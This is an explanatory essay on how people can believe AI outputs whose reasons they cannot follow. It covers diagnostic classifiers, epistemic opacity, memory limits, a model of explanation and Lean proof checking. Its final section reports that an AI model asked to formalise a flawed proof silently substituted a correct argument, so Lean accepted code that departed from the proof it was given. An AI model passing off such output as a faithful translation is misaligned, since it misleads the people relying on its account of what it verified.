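# Believing what machines find when people cannot follow the reasons

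## What it is to know something without understanding it

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now produce medical diagnoses, scientific predictions and mathematical proofs whose reasons people often cannot follow. Many of these results are correct, but a person who receives one has to decide how far to believe it and whether to act on it, usually without the explanation a human expert could offer. Philosophers have studied the general problem as part of the theory of knowledge and testimony. Psychologists and computer scientists have tested how people treat a machine's answers with and without an explanation.

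A doctor photographs a patient's mole and runs the picture through a screening program, which returns the word "malignant". The program is usually right, but it gives no reason. Such software has reached ordinary practice. *Market-approved convolutional neural network tasked with classifying skin lesions* (Miller, Stapelberg and colleagues, 2025) tested one such program in Australian primary care clinics. These programs are typically neural networks, which use a very large number of numerical weights to turn a picture into a classification. Training on labelled pictures sets the weights, and the engineers who run the training cannot work out what each weight contributes. Philosophers call this epistemic opacity, meaning that a person cannot know all the steps that matter to whether the result is right.

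### Belief, knowledge and understanding

The doctor believes the verdict if she takes it to be true. If she believes it only because the program returned it, without assessing any reasons, she is deferring to the program.

Knowing something takes more than believing it. As Ichikawa and Steup (2026) point out in *The Analysis of Knowledge*, people do not know the things they are wrong about. If the mole is harmless, the doctor never knew that it was malignant, however sure she felt. A true belief is not always knowledge either. If a nurse has circled the mole in ink, the program responds to the ink, and the mole happens to be malignant, the doctor's belief is true by luck, because the program would also have called a harmless mole malignant if it had been circled. *DermArtifactDB*, a collection of annotated skin images, lists ink and ruler marks among the artefacts with a documented effect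 on diagnostic software. Most philosophers hold that a true belief has to come from good evidence or a reliable process to count as knowledge. A program with a strong record on similar moles might be such a process. A biopsy removes the doubt, and doctors need one for a formal diagnosis anyway, according to *Diagnostic and Prognostic Deep Learning Applications for Histological Assessment of Cutaneous Melanoma*.

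After the biopsy, the doctor knows that the mole is malignant, but she may still not understand why. Understanding means grasping the reason for something well enough to apply that reason to new cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) gives the example of a person who can know that it is raining by looking out of the window, while knowing very little about what rain is or why it is falling.

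Philosophers disagree about what understanding adds to knowledge. Grimm, in *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes*, describes a prominent view, with roots in Aristotle, that a person who knows that an eclipse occurred comes to understand why by learning its cause. But people can learn causes by hearsay. If the program added "because the border is irregular", the doctor could accept that sentence as blindly as she accepted the verdict. The philosopher Alison Hills makes this point about moral claims, and concludes that understanding also requires what she calls cognitive control, the ability to draw further inferences from the relation between a reason and what it supports. Other philosophers reply that ordinary knowledge already includes such abilities. For example, a driver knows that a traffic light is red only if she would have noticed if it were green. Morita (2024), in *Irreducibility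 of Understanding-Why to Knowledge of Cause*, counts the question among the most debated in the field. Either way, the doctor who has only the sentence can do less with it than a colleague who sees how borders bear on cancer, and that difference can be tested.

### Testing for understanding

One test of understanding is whether a person can say what would have happened if things had been different. A mechanic who understands engines can make sense of one she has never seen, and can predict how changing one part will affect the others. The familiar signs that a mole may be malignant are an irregular border, asymmetry, colour, diameter, change over time, and how it compares with the patient's other moles. A doctor who understands how these signs bear on malignancy can answer a patient who asks, "What if it had looked exactly like this for ten years?" A doctor who has only a program's result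 could give the program another photograph, but that wouldn't answer the question, because a single photograph doesn't show that a mole has stayed the same for ten years.

Exceptions also test understanding. A dark patch that appears under a runner's toenail after a hard race is new and changes colour, so someone working from a memorised list of warning signs might call it suspicious. A person who knows that these signs matter because they reflect abnormal growth of pigment cells will at least ask whether the patch is blood.

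If the doctor tries to teach a colleague, she can pass on the verdict in a sentence, as one traveller tells another that the train arrives at 4:15. The classicist Myles Burnyeat argued that understanding cannot be passed on this way, and a lecturer may explain diabetes clearly while her students still do not understand it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also records the opposing view. Someone who arrives late and says "traffic" seems to pass on an understanding of the delay at once, because the listener already has the background to make use of the word. On that view, a short explanation might be enough for a dermatologist but useless to the patient.

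Accuracy is a poor substitute for these tests. In *Machine understanding* (2026), Chen, Grimm and colleagues imagine two systems that predict how far an object falls in a given time. One looks up the distance in a table of past measurements and is right for 83 percent of the inputs on some assessment. The other uses Newton's formula, *d* = ½*gt*², which ignores air resistance, and is right for only 76 percent. For a time missing from the table, the formula still gives a usable answer, while the table gives none. If understanding consists in what a system can do, including in new cases, the system with the formula understands more despite its lower score. A doctor with a thick file of past verdicts is in much the same position as the system with the table. Asking her whether she feels that she understands is not enough either, since the philosopher Henk de Regt has argued that the feeling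 is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding.

### What may count as an explanation

Several things are called explanations of an AI output. A program that assesses photographs of moles may mark the areas that most affected its calculation, which engineers call a saliency map. It may show a similar earlier photograph with that patient's biopsy result. It may set out an argument that a reader can check step by step, as in a mathematical proof; for a mole, this could be a points scheme that adds up scores for border, colour and diameter. Or it may attach a rationale in a few sentences of ordinary prose, like those that language models produce. Such prose can read well but have little to do with the calculation, so researchers call an explanation "faithful" only if it states what actually produced the output.

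Researchers can also alter an image and see how a classifier's verdict changes. In *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023) studied five classifiers, using generative AI to make versions of skin images that tipped a classifier towards "benign" or "malignant". Human experts then noted how the images in each pair differed. According to *More than skin deep* (2024), a report from the University of Washington's Allen School of computer science, the team inferred each classifier's reasoning from how strongly an attribute swayed the verdict and how often the experts found that attribute among the altered images.

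*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018) surveyed more than 250 social science publications on explanation and found that people ask why one thing happened instead of another. The doctor wants to know why the verdict was "malignant" when a similar mole last week came out benign. People also expect one or two selected causes rather than a complete list, and they expect the explainer to take account of what they already believe. They find statistics less satisfying than causes. A statistic such as "the program is right nine times in ten" gives the doctor a good reason to believe the verdict but doesn't explain why the mole is malignant.

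Explaining how a program reached its diagnosis is also different from explaining the disease. A saliency map that highlights the border of a lesion shows the doctor which part of the image influenced the diagnosis, but not how an irregular border is related to cancer. Similarly, a driver can form a belief about the fuel by reading the gauge, but taking the gauge apart would teach him about the gauge rather than the fuel.

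Sullivan (2022) uses this distinction to argue, in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, that scientists can learn about a phenomenon from a model whose workings they cannot follow, provided that independent evidence connects the model to the phenomenon. Lack of that evidence, which Sullivan calls link uncertainty, limits understanding more than opacity does. The argument compares three neural networks that are about equally opaque. The first classifies moles, and decades of dermatology already connect the look of a mole with melanoma. The second, Deep Patient, predicts dozens of diseases from medical records, but it did badly on uncomplicated diabetes. Its makers suspected that this was because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups, so a test on the record reveals little about who is at risk. That suggests the network was partly tracking doctors' decisions to order tests.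 The third guesses sexual orientation from dating-site photographs. Given five pictures of each man, it could tell which of two men was gay 91 percent of the time, and its makers offered the result as support for a theory about hormones before birth. Yet many of the features it used were grooming and poses for profile pictures, which have nothing to do with hormones, so its high accuracy brought no understanding of where sexual orientation comes from.

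The comparison is persuasive about whole fields of research. It helps the doctor less when the program flags a mole with none of the familiar signs, because she cannot connect the verdict to anything in existing dermatology. She would then want to know how the program works, if only to judge whether to believe it. Sullivan grants that knowledge of the model has this use. Saliency maps have shown that one classifier distinguished wolves from dogs by the snow in the background, and anyone who knows that the melanoma network was trained mainly on pictures of white skin will put less trust in its verdicts on darker skin.

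### How a verdict should move a belief

Bayes' rule gives the arithmetic for changing a belief when evidence arrives. In its odds form, the rule is

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

The prior is the probability that a person gives a claim before seeing the new evidence. Odds express that probability as a ratio, so one in five becomes 1 to 4. The likelihood ratio measures how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The posterior odds are the odds the person should hold after seeing the evidence.

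In an invented example, 1 in 21 of the moles that patients bring to a general clinic is malignant, so the prior odds are 1 to 20. The program returns "malignant" for 90 of every 100 malignant moles and 10 of every 100 harmless ones, so the likelihood ratio is 90 ÷ 10, or 9. Multiplying the prior odds by 9 gives posterior odds of 9 to 20, a probability of about 31 percent. Counting the moles gives the same result. Of 2,100 moles, 100 are malignant and 2,000 are harmless. The program flags 90 of the malignant ones and 200 of the harmless ones, so 90 of the 290 flagged moles, or about 31 percent, are malignant.

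This program classifies nine moles in ten correctly, but most of its "malignant" verdicts are still false alarms because few of the moles it examines are malignant. In a specialist clinic where half the moles are malignant, the prior odds are 1 to 1, the posterior odds are 9 to 1, and the same verdict is 90 percent likely to be correct. Knowing that the program is usually right is therefore not enough, because the doctor also needs to know how common the disease is among her patients.

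An explanation can also change the calculation. If a saliency map shows that the program responded to the nurse's ink, and the program flags inked moles whether or not they are malignant, the likelihood ratio falls to 1 and the doctor is back to her prior estimate of the chance that the mole is malignant.

Often she will not have the figures. The manufacturer may not publish error rates for patients like hers, and nobody may have counted the malignant moles in her clinic. She will still form a belief, using a default prior, which is the assumption a person falls back on when they know nothing specific about the case. One doctor assumes that a company would not sell a medical program that often fails. Her colleague assumes that software misses signs a trained doctor would notice. They can reach very different conclusions from the same verdict on the same mole without either making a mistake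 in arithmetic.

### Trust and reliance

Much work on explainable AI rests on what Miller calls a running hypothesis: users who can see into a system will understand it better and therefore trust it. But trust is an attitude and reliance is the act of going along with an AI's output, so either can occur without the other. A doctor who thinks little of the program may still order a biopsy after every "malignant" verdict because the clinic's rules require it. Another may trust it completely but not order a biopsy because the patient refuses. A doctor can also rely on the program without believing that the mole is malignant. If the chance of malignancy is 31 percent, the doctor should think the mole is probably harmless, but a biopsy is still sensible.

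Overreliance means accepting an AI's output when it is wrong. Appropriate reliance means accepting the output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, so a doctor who rejects a correct warning also fails to rely appropriately. Researchers measure these in several ways, but the definitions all depend on how the case turned out. If a doctor accepts a verdict that deserved 90 percent confidence and it turns out to be false, she has overrelied, though she may have made no error in her reasoning. To rely appropriately every time, she would have to tell the AI's correct verdicts from its wrong ones, and a one-word output gives her almost no way to do that.

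When people cannot follow a machine's reasons, they must base any belief in its answer on something else, such as the program's track record, a second test, the manufacturer's reputation or a hunch about computers. Philosophy and probability theory bear on what they should rely on when no explanation is available, but experiments are needed to find out what doctors, patients and mathematicians actually rely on.

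## Why some machine reasoning cannot be explained to people

A doctor may be unable to follow a diagnostic program because the manufacturer keeps its workings secret, because she lacks the training to understand them, or because the calculation would take longer than her lifetime to work through. A court order would deal with the secrecy, and a few years of study would deal with the lack of training. The remaining obstacle comes from the size of the calculation and the limits of human memory, and even an honest and willing explainer may run out of time before finding a way to explain the reasons.

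### Epistemic opacity

Philosophers took the term "epistemic opacity" from Paul Humphreys's work on computer simulations, which are programs that calculate how something such as the climate changes over time. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements", the steps that matter to the result. The process is *essentially* opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. Humphreys thought most processes in computational science were essentially opaque to humans, because the calculations are too fast and too complex for any person or group to reproduce in practice. He traced this opacity to the 1940s, when electronic computers first let scientists derive predictions from theories through calculations that nobody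 could inspect in full.

A process can be opaque to one person and not to another. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) calls opacity "perspectival" when it arises only for some users of an algorithm. But the basic definition, taken literally, makes a recipe opaque to a cook who hasn't finished reading it. Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, objects that ignorance is a sign of opacity only if something prevents the person from knowing.

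Beisbart also asks which steps are supposed to matter. If the whole calculation that turns a photograph into a verdict counts as one step, the doctor knows its input and result, and little seems hidden. If every multiplication counts as a step, nobody can know them all, but it is doubtful that each one matters. Durán and Formanek (2019), in *Grounds for trust*, avoid this difficulty by treating the calculation as a justification, which they call opaque when a person cannot reach and survey all of its steps. Beisbart traces the idea of surveying to an older debate about mathematical proofs too long for anyone to check by hand.

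What matters in an explanation may also depend on who is asking. Zednik (2019) points out in *Solving the Black Box Problem* that some people want an explanation in terms of a network's individual parameters, while others need one that refers to something more general. An engineer looking for a fault may need to know the value of a particular weight. A patient who asks whether the program uses colour can get an answer from experiments on altered photographs, without anyone examining the weights.

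### Secrecy, training and scale

In 2016 the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three reasons algorithms can be opaque: companies and governments keep them secret, most people cannot read code, and machine-learning systems work at a scale and in a way that do not match human reasoning.

Secrecy is the easiest obstacle to remove, at least in principle. A manufacturer can publish its program's weights, or a regulator can demand them. But the doctor would then receive a very large file of numbers, which the engineers who trained the network already have. Stein and Raidl (2026) point out in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* that even designers with full access to the training process may not understand how the network learned.

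Study can partly make up for a lack of training. A doctor who took courses in programming and statistics could read the code that runs the network and would know what a weight is. But she could not become an expert in everything. Beisbart cites the philosopher Cyrille Imbert's observation that experts from different fields often run a simulation together, so expertise in one field is not enough to understand the whole simulation.

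Even people with all the relevant training may be unable to follow a system because of its scale. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) distinguishes this from illiteracy, since someone may be competent to understand how a machine functions but unable to follow so many weights and connections. The paper also describes systems that are opaque in principle rather than in practice, which no user or developer is in a position to understand. It gives machine learning as an example, because a trained system has set part of its own program, and people may not know which parts came from human instructions and which from patterns in the data.

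Some machine reasoning cannot be explained to people partly because of how networks are trained. A learning algorithm compares the network's predictions with the correct labels, changes the network's weights to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. The weights don't have to represent anything that people have a word for. In older methods, scientists chose the features a program would use, such as the diameter of a mole, but a deep network builds its own features and spreads each one across many parts of the network. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) recounts that Humphreys called the result "representational opacity". Someone who read every number in the network might still not recognise what the numbers represent.

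Stein and Raidl argue that some of the opacity of learning may be impossible to remove. They compare training to the complex systems that natural scientists study, in which small initial differences can grow into large ones. A network's final weights depend on its initial weights and training data, and the training process feeds back on itself. Removing these properties would fundamentally change how networks learn. But this argument is about how the weights got their values. A person might be able to find out what a finished network does without knowing its history, much as a mechanic can understand an engine without knowing how engineers designed it.

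When a calculation is too large for people to follow, they can sometimes replace it with one they can follow. Humphreys accepted that the opacity would disappear if mathematicians found an exact solution to equations that a computer now solves step by step. Beisbart mentions Newman's suggestion that programmers could avoid the opacity of simulations by constructing the software appropriately. Neither remedy enables anyone to follow the original calculation, and there is no guarantee that a followable substitute exists for a given network.

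### The limits of memory and time

Working memory is the small store where people keep information while using it. In 1956 the psychologist George Miller put short-term memory at about seven "chunks". Cowan (2001), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, lowered the figure to about four, and Cowan (2010), in *The Magical Mystery Four*, gave a range of three to five meaningful items for young adults. Psychologists still disagree about what sets the limit. According to *Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity*, some think memory has a fixed number of slots, while others think items share a limited resource, so people remember each one less precisely when they hold more of them.

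A chunk is whatever a person has learned to treat as a unit. *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* describes experiments in which Chen and Cowan gave people lists of single words or of well-learned word pairs. When participants could not rehearse the words silently, they recalled about three chunks in either case, so those given pairs remembered about twice as many words. Similarly, a dermatologist can treat "irregular border" as one item, where a student has to keep several details in mind. But she has no chunk for a feature that a network has learned and no dermatologist has named.

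Relating variables to one another is harder than remembering a list. Suppose the size of a mole matters more in older patients, and how much more depends on their skin type. To work out the effect of size, a person has to consider age and skin type at the same time. Statisticians call this a three-way interaction. In *How many variables can humans process?*, Halford, Baker and colleagues (2005) asked people to interpret graphs of such interactions. Participants were significantly slower and less accurate on four-way interactions than on three-way ones, and they did no better than chance on a five-way interaction. Their confidence fell too, according to a University of Queensland (2005) press release.

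The researchers chose problems that people could not easily break into smaller parts. Many real problems can be broken up, and people can then keep track of much more by writing down intermediate results. For instance, a doctor using a points scheme for moles can score the border, write the number down and forget it while she scores the colour. A deep network's reasoning is harder to divide in this way, because the effect of one part of the picture can depend on many other parts at once.

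Pen and paper do not solve the shortage of time. People silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute, according to *How many words do we read per minute?*, Marc Brysbaert's analysis of 190 studies with 18,573 participants. If each weight took as long to read as one word, a doctor who read for eight hours every day would need about seven months to read a network of 25 million weights and about 2,400 years to read one of 100 billion.

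If a machine does 4 billion multiplications to classify a photograph of a mole as malignant, a person who checked one every second without sleeping would finish in about 127 years. A thousand people could share the work and finish in about 46 days, but they still would not know why the machine reached that result.

Beisbart makes a similar point with an imaginary "super-scientist" called Susan, who knows every relevant detail of a simulation's computations and has checked them all. She may still not see which earlier steps account for a later one, or what would have happened if one of them had gone differently. More time would give her more knowledge of the steps, but not necessarily an understanding of them. Beisbart therefore treats a method as opaque to the extent that people find it difficult to know and to understand why its outcomes arise.

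By that standard, a climate simulation is less opaque than the number of its steps suggests. Beisbart's example is a Met Office model that predicted average sea level would rise by 0.44 metres between 1990 and 2100. A scientist can know why the model gave that figure if she knows its starting conditions, its equations for the ocean and atmosphere, and the tests showing that the computer solved those equations closely enough. She would find it much harder to say how the figure would change if the model treated clouds differently. The doctor with a skin classifier has less information with which to explain its result, because nobody wrote equations relating moles to cancer for the program to solve.

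### Explanation as a search for common ground

People usually explain something by finding an idea they share with the listener and building on it, rather than by reciting every step. A molecular biologist explaining protein folding to a computer scientist might start from optimisation. *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin, 2025) models explanation as a search for a shared idea, and argues that the search can fail even when both parties are honest, want the same outcome and communicate perfectly.

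In their model, the explainer has a network of N_R concepts, including the one that needs explaining. The listener already has N_K of the others. At each step the explainer tries one concept, which lowers both parties' net benefit. If the listener shares it, the explainer can build a chain of links from it to the target, and the listener accepts the chain, however long. Both parties then receive a single benefit, B. If the listener does not share the concept, they can try another or give up. Truong and colleagues assume that every concept in the explainer's network links to every other, so the explainer can try them in any order.

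The expected number of steps is N_R/(N_K + 1). With 1,000 concepts and 9 shared, that is 100. If the 999 concepts other than the target are put in random order, the 9 shared concepts divide the remaining 990 into 10 groups, counting those before the first shared concept and those after the last. The groups contain 99 concepts on average, so the explainer fails 99 times on average before succeeding. If the listener shared 99 concepts instead of 9, the search would take 10 steps on average.

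### When to stop explaining

The parties do not know how many concepts they share, so after each failure they must decide whether another attempt is worthwhile. Truong and colleagues first consider a uniform prior, under which the parties are equally likely to share any number of concepts, from none to all N_R − 1. The parties then expect to share half the concepts, and the first attempt has an expected benefit of B/2. Each failure gives them reason to think they share fewer than they had supposed.

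A thought experiment shows how quickly the expected benefit falls. Give every concept a random number between 0 and 1, draw one more random number as a threshold, and call a concept shared if its number is below the threshold. The threshold is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so every overlap is equally likely, as the uniform prior requires. The first *t* attempts all fail only if the threshold is the lowest of *t* + 1 random numbers, and the chance of that is 1/(*t* + 1). By the same reasoning, the chance that the first *t* − 1 attempts all fail is 1/*t*. If the parties have already failed *t* − 1 times, the chance of failing again at step *t* is therefore

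1/(*t* + 1) ÷ 1/*t* = *t*/(*t* + 1).

That leaves a 1/(*t* + 1) chance of success and an expected benefit of B/(*t* + 1). The expected benefit falls from B/2 to B/3 to B/4 and so on, whatever the size of the explainer's network.

Truong and colleagues print a different formula for the second step:

B(N_R − 1)(N_R − 5) / [3(N_R − 3)(N_R − 2)].

The printed formula does not simplify to B/3, and it conflicts with the paper's equation for updating the prior. That equation gives an expected overlap of (N_R − 2)/3 after one failure. Since N_R − 2 concepts remain, the next attempt has a one-in-three chance of success. The error makes little difference in a large network. With 1,000 concepts and a benefit of 100, the formula gives 33.30 instead of 33.33.

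The expected benefit keeps falling, so the parties should stop once it drops below the cost of the next step. Suppose B is 100 and each step costs 5. At step 19 the expected benefit is 100/20, or 5, so the parties break even. At step 20 it is about 4.76, which is below the cost. If they take the break-even step, they therefore give up after 19 failures. The table shows how their expectations compare with their real chances if they share 9 concepts out of 1,000.

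| Step | Expected benefit if all earlier steps failed | Chance of success by this step, under the uniform prior | Chance of success by this step, with 9 shared concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50% | 1% |
| 4 | 20 | 80% | 4% |
| 9 | 10 | 90% | 8% |
| 19 | 5 | 95% | 16% |

The parties therefore give up about 84 times in 100 without having found any of the 9 concepts that would have worked. Giving up is reasonable, because if they had known the overlap from the start, they would have expected to spend 500 on a search worth 100 and would not have begun.

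The low success rate depends heavily on the numbers used in the model. The parties expected to share about 500 concepts but shared only 9. If the penalty for each step were 0.5 instead of 5, they would continue for up to 199 steps and succeed about 87 percent of the time. Truong and colleagues write that explanation is sometimes "impossible", but their model supports the weaker conclusion that people may reasonably stop before they find an explanation that exists.

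### What the model leaves out

The parties in this example give up because each failure lowers their estimate of how much they share, and whether it does so depends on their prior. Suppose the biologist knows from experience that computer scientists share one in ten of her concepts, and that whether they share one has no bearing on whether they share another. Failing with "amino acid" then teaches her nothing about her chances with "energy". If B is 100, every attempt has an expected benefit of 10, however many have failed. If a step costs 5, she should continue until she succeeds, which takes about ten steps on average. If it costs 15, she should never start.

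When the parties know exactly how many concepts they share, failure is even encouraging. It eliminates a useless concept and leaves a higher proportion of useful ones. Truong and colleagues give a general condition that covers these cases. If the prior for the number of shared concepts has mean μ and variance V, the second attempt has a higher expected benefit than the first when

V/μ < 1 − μ/(N_R − 1).

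If the parties share each concept independently at a known rate *q*, both sides equal 1 − *q*, and the benefit stays the same. Truong and colleagues also ran simulations with 300 concepts and an expected overlap of 10. When the variance was half the mean, the benefit rose and then fell, and when the variance was at least as large as the mean, the benefit fell throughout.

It is realistic to assume that an explainer is unsure what knowledge they share with the listener. Someone who has tried several familiar ideas without success may well start to wonder whether the listener knows the subject at all. But people can reduce that uncertainty through experience. For example, a company that has watched hundreds of dermatologists use its program could estimate fairly well what the next one will know.

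A good explainer would also avoid trying concepts at random. Truong and colleagues describe an engineer explaining a diagnostic system to a doctor. The engineer might start with the mathematics of training when it would be better to compare the system to seeking second opinions, which doctors already know about. An engineer who considered the listener would probably start with that comparison. If he could narrow the 999 candidate concepts to 50 that still included all 9 shared ones, the expected search would fall from 100 steps to about 5. Asking the doctor whether she had studied statistics might rule dozens of candidates in or out at once. Truong and colleagues regard a fully connected network as the most favourable case for explanation, but an explainer who knows something about the listener can do much better than their random search.

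They also conclude that greater expertise makes an AI system harder to explain, because there are more concepts to search. This is true if the number of shared concepts stays the same. With 2,000 concepts and 9 shared, the expected search doubles to 200 steps. But if the system's extra knowledge raises the number shared to 19, the expected search is still 100 steps. For example, a language model trained on school textbooks as well as medical journals has learned much that its users also know.

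The model also leaves out partial explanations, since the parties receive either the whole benefit or none of it. But a patient who learns only which part of the photograph the program responded to has still learned something useful.

Some of the other assumptions make explanation look easier than it is. One is that the listener accepts a chain of reasoning of any length, but people struggle to relate more than four variables and would soon lose track of a long chain. Another is that the explainer can put every concept into words, but engineers cannot do this for many of the features inside a neural network. An explanation might therefore fail for a real program even if the first attempt to find a shared concept succeeded, because a person must also be able to follow the reasoning from that concept to the verdict.

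### Whether trust has to follow

Truong and colleagues say that when explanation fails, users must either reject a valuable output or accept it because they trust the system's competence. Users can often reject it, since a doctor who ignores the program can still examine the mole herself and loses only what the program would have added. She needs to trust the program only if she wants to use its answer and has no other way to check it.

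People can often check an answer without following the reasoning behind it. If a computer reports that 8,051 equals 83 × 97, anyone can multiply the two numbers without knowing how the computer found them. Similarly, a doctor can check a diagnosis with a biopsy. Truong and colleagues recommend independent verification, and suggest that AI systems build up track records in particular fields, as calculators have done in arithmetic. This weakens the claim in their title, since a user who has checked an answer independently does not have to take it on trust.

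Checking still requires some trust, because the doctor has to trust the pathologist who examines the biopsy. But she can ask how often pathologists are right without understanding the program. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that accepting an answer on trust does not bring understanding. They also worry that people could come to trust a language model because of its glib explanations, and then ask for fewer explanations later.

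Some answers are hard to check and risky to reject. If a program predicts that a patient will have a heart attack within ten years, the doctor has to decide about treatment before she can see whether it was right, and the patient could die if she ignores an accurate warning. If nobody can explain the prediction to her in time, she has to base her decision on other evidence that the program is reliable.

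## Mathematical proofs that are checked but not understood

Mathematicians can be sure of a theorem that nobody can explain, because a computer can check a proof too long for any person to follow. Unlike a biopsy, which shows whether one mole is malignant, a proof checker can show in a day that a theorem holds in all of the infinitely many cases it covers.

In formal verification, someone writes a proof as code, and a small, trusted program checks every logical step. During 2026, AI systems and people working with them produced such proofs for some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Since the 1970s, when two mathematicians used a computer to settle a question about colouring maps, philosophers have argued about whether people should accept a proof that only a machine has checked.

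### The four-colour theorem

According to the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two regions with a shared border have the same colour. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken announced a proof in 1976. They showed that if any map needed a fifth colour, the smallest such map would have to contain at least one of nearly 2,000 particular arrangements of regions. A computer then showed that none of these arrangements could occur in that map, because a four-colouring of a slightly smaller map could always be adapted to fit. So there is no smallest map that needs a fifth colour, and therefore no such map at all. The computer ran for more than a thousand hours, and nobody could repeat the calculation by hand.

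The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that mathematicians who accepted the four-color theorem had changed what they meant by a proof. Proofs had always been surveyable, meaning that a mathematician could read one from beginning to end and see that it was right. Nobody had surveyed all of Appel and Haken's proof, so belief in the theorem rested partly on a computer experiment. Tymoczko imagined Martian mathematicians who accept whatever a genius called Simon tells them, and asked how appealing to a computer was different.

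Paul Teller replied in *Computer Proof* (1980) that people need to survey a proof to check it, but that this doesn't make surveyability part of what a proof is. On his view, mathematicians had gained a new way of checking proofs without changing the concept of proof. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker, in *The Four-Color Theorem and Mathematical Proof* (1980), denied that the reliance on experience was new, since someone who does a long multiplication on paper also assumes that she copied the digits correctly and that her way of calculating is reliable.

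These replies are convincing about proof in general, but a mathematician could still worry that Appel and Haken's own program contained a mistake. Georges Gonthier removed most of that worry in 2005 by checking the whole proof, including the computer calculations, with Coq, a general-purpose proof checker. His work made it no clearer why four colours are enough. The mathematician William Thurston had already suggested, in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), that his colleagues were uneasy about the theorem because they wanted to understand it, and that their unease had little to do with doubt.

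### What a check in Lean establishes

The best-known AI proofs of 2026 use Lean, a programming language that Microsoft developed in the early 2010s to verify software, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. A proof in Lean starts with a formal statement of the theorem. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, introduces the language with the theorem that the square of an odd number is odd, where a number *n* is odd if *n* = 2*k* + 1 for some number *k*.

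The mathematical argument takes one line. If *n* = 2*k* + 1, then

*n*² = 4*k*² + 4*k* + 1 = 2(2*k*² + 2*k*) + 1,

so 2*k*² + 2*k* is the number that the definition requires. A mathematician or an AI writes instructions for building this argument, and Lean expands them into a complete record in which every step follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. A short program called the kernel then goes through the record and rejects it if any step breaks the rules. It makes no difference where the record came from. An AI may have tried thousands of faulty arguments first, as Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* points out, but only an argument that passes counts.

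Proofs in Lean start from axioms, which the kernel accepts without proof. Lean has three standard axioms. The first makes two statements equal if each implies the other. The second lets mathematicians treat related objects as the same, as they do when they count 1/2 and 2/4 as one number. The third lets them pick an element from any collection that isn't empty. Authors can add other axioms, so a dishonest author could add the theorem itself as an axiom and then prove it in one line. Lean also has a keyword, "sorry", that fills a gap in an unfinished proof. Anyone can ask Lean to list the axioms behind a finished proof, and the list will show any added axioms and whether the proof relies on "sorry".

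The kernel might contain a bug, and Lean has had bugs. Programmers have therefore written kernels in several languages, because the same bug is unlikely to appear in all of them. An author can export a proof so that others can check it with a kernel of their choice.

No kernel can check whether a statement means what its author intended. Suppose someone proving that the square of an odd number is odd leaves out the "+ 1" and defines an odd number as one for which *n* = 2*k*. The square of 2*k* is 2(2*k*²), which also fits the definition, so Lean accepts the proof. But the theorem is now about even numbers, and somebody has to read the definition to notice the mistake.

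*Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes a project that included a formal statement of the Riemann Hypothesis for Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which takes one complex number to another. Its zeros, the inputs where it equals zero, determine how closely the prime numbers follow their expected distribution. In Mathlib's version, if the zeta function is zero at *s*, and *s* is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of *s* is 1/2. The statement mentions 1 because the zeta function is undefined there, but functions in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns a value there.

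A number theorist checking this statement also has to read Mathlib's definition of the zeta function and the definitions it depends on. This is much less work than reading a proof of the hypothesis. In Tymoczko's terms, people can survey the statement even when they cannot survey the proof.

Formal proofs are long because Lean requires every step, including those mathematicians usually leave out because a trained reader can supply them. The ratio of a formal proof's length to that of the human original is called the "de Bruijn factor" (the blog Computational Complexity, 2026). Formalisation also used to be slow. In Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI*, the mathematician Floris van Doorn estimated that formalising a one-page textbook proof took several days or even weeks.

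AI has made translating mathematics into Lean much faster. Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that the start-up Axiom Math used AI agents to turn the Stacks Project, a reference work of about 7,654 pages, into about 16 million lines of Lean. One person translating a page a week would have needed about 147 years.

### When the paper and the code differ

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute named seven Millennium Prize Problems and offered $1 million for solving each. One concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which engineers use to model how liquids and gases flow. Mathematicians did not know whether a flow that starts smooth and obeys the equations always stays smooth or can "blow up" and stop making sense after a finite time. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI released a 166-page proof by its AI that blow-up can happen, together with Lean code.

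Valid code does not show that the written proof it was translated from is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) demonstrated this on 6 October in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. One of their examples is the true theorem that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, a faulty proof that rewrites the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², and asked for the same argument in Lean. At *x* = 0 that product is −1, whereas the original expression is 1. The model instead used the correct product, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and returned code that Lean accepted, even though the proof it had been given was wrong.

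When an AI formalizes a long proof and its only goal is code that Lean accepts, it drafts the code with the written proof as a guide, runs it through Lean, and revises it until it passes. Lean tests only whether the code proves the theorem, so the code may depart from the written proof. If a written step is wrong, the AI has to find another route to get the code accepted, and it may take another route even when the step is right.

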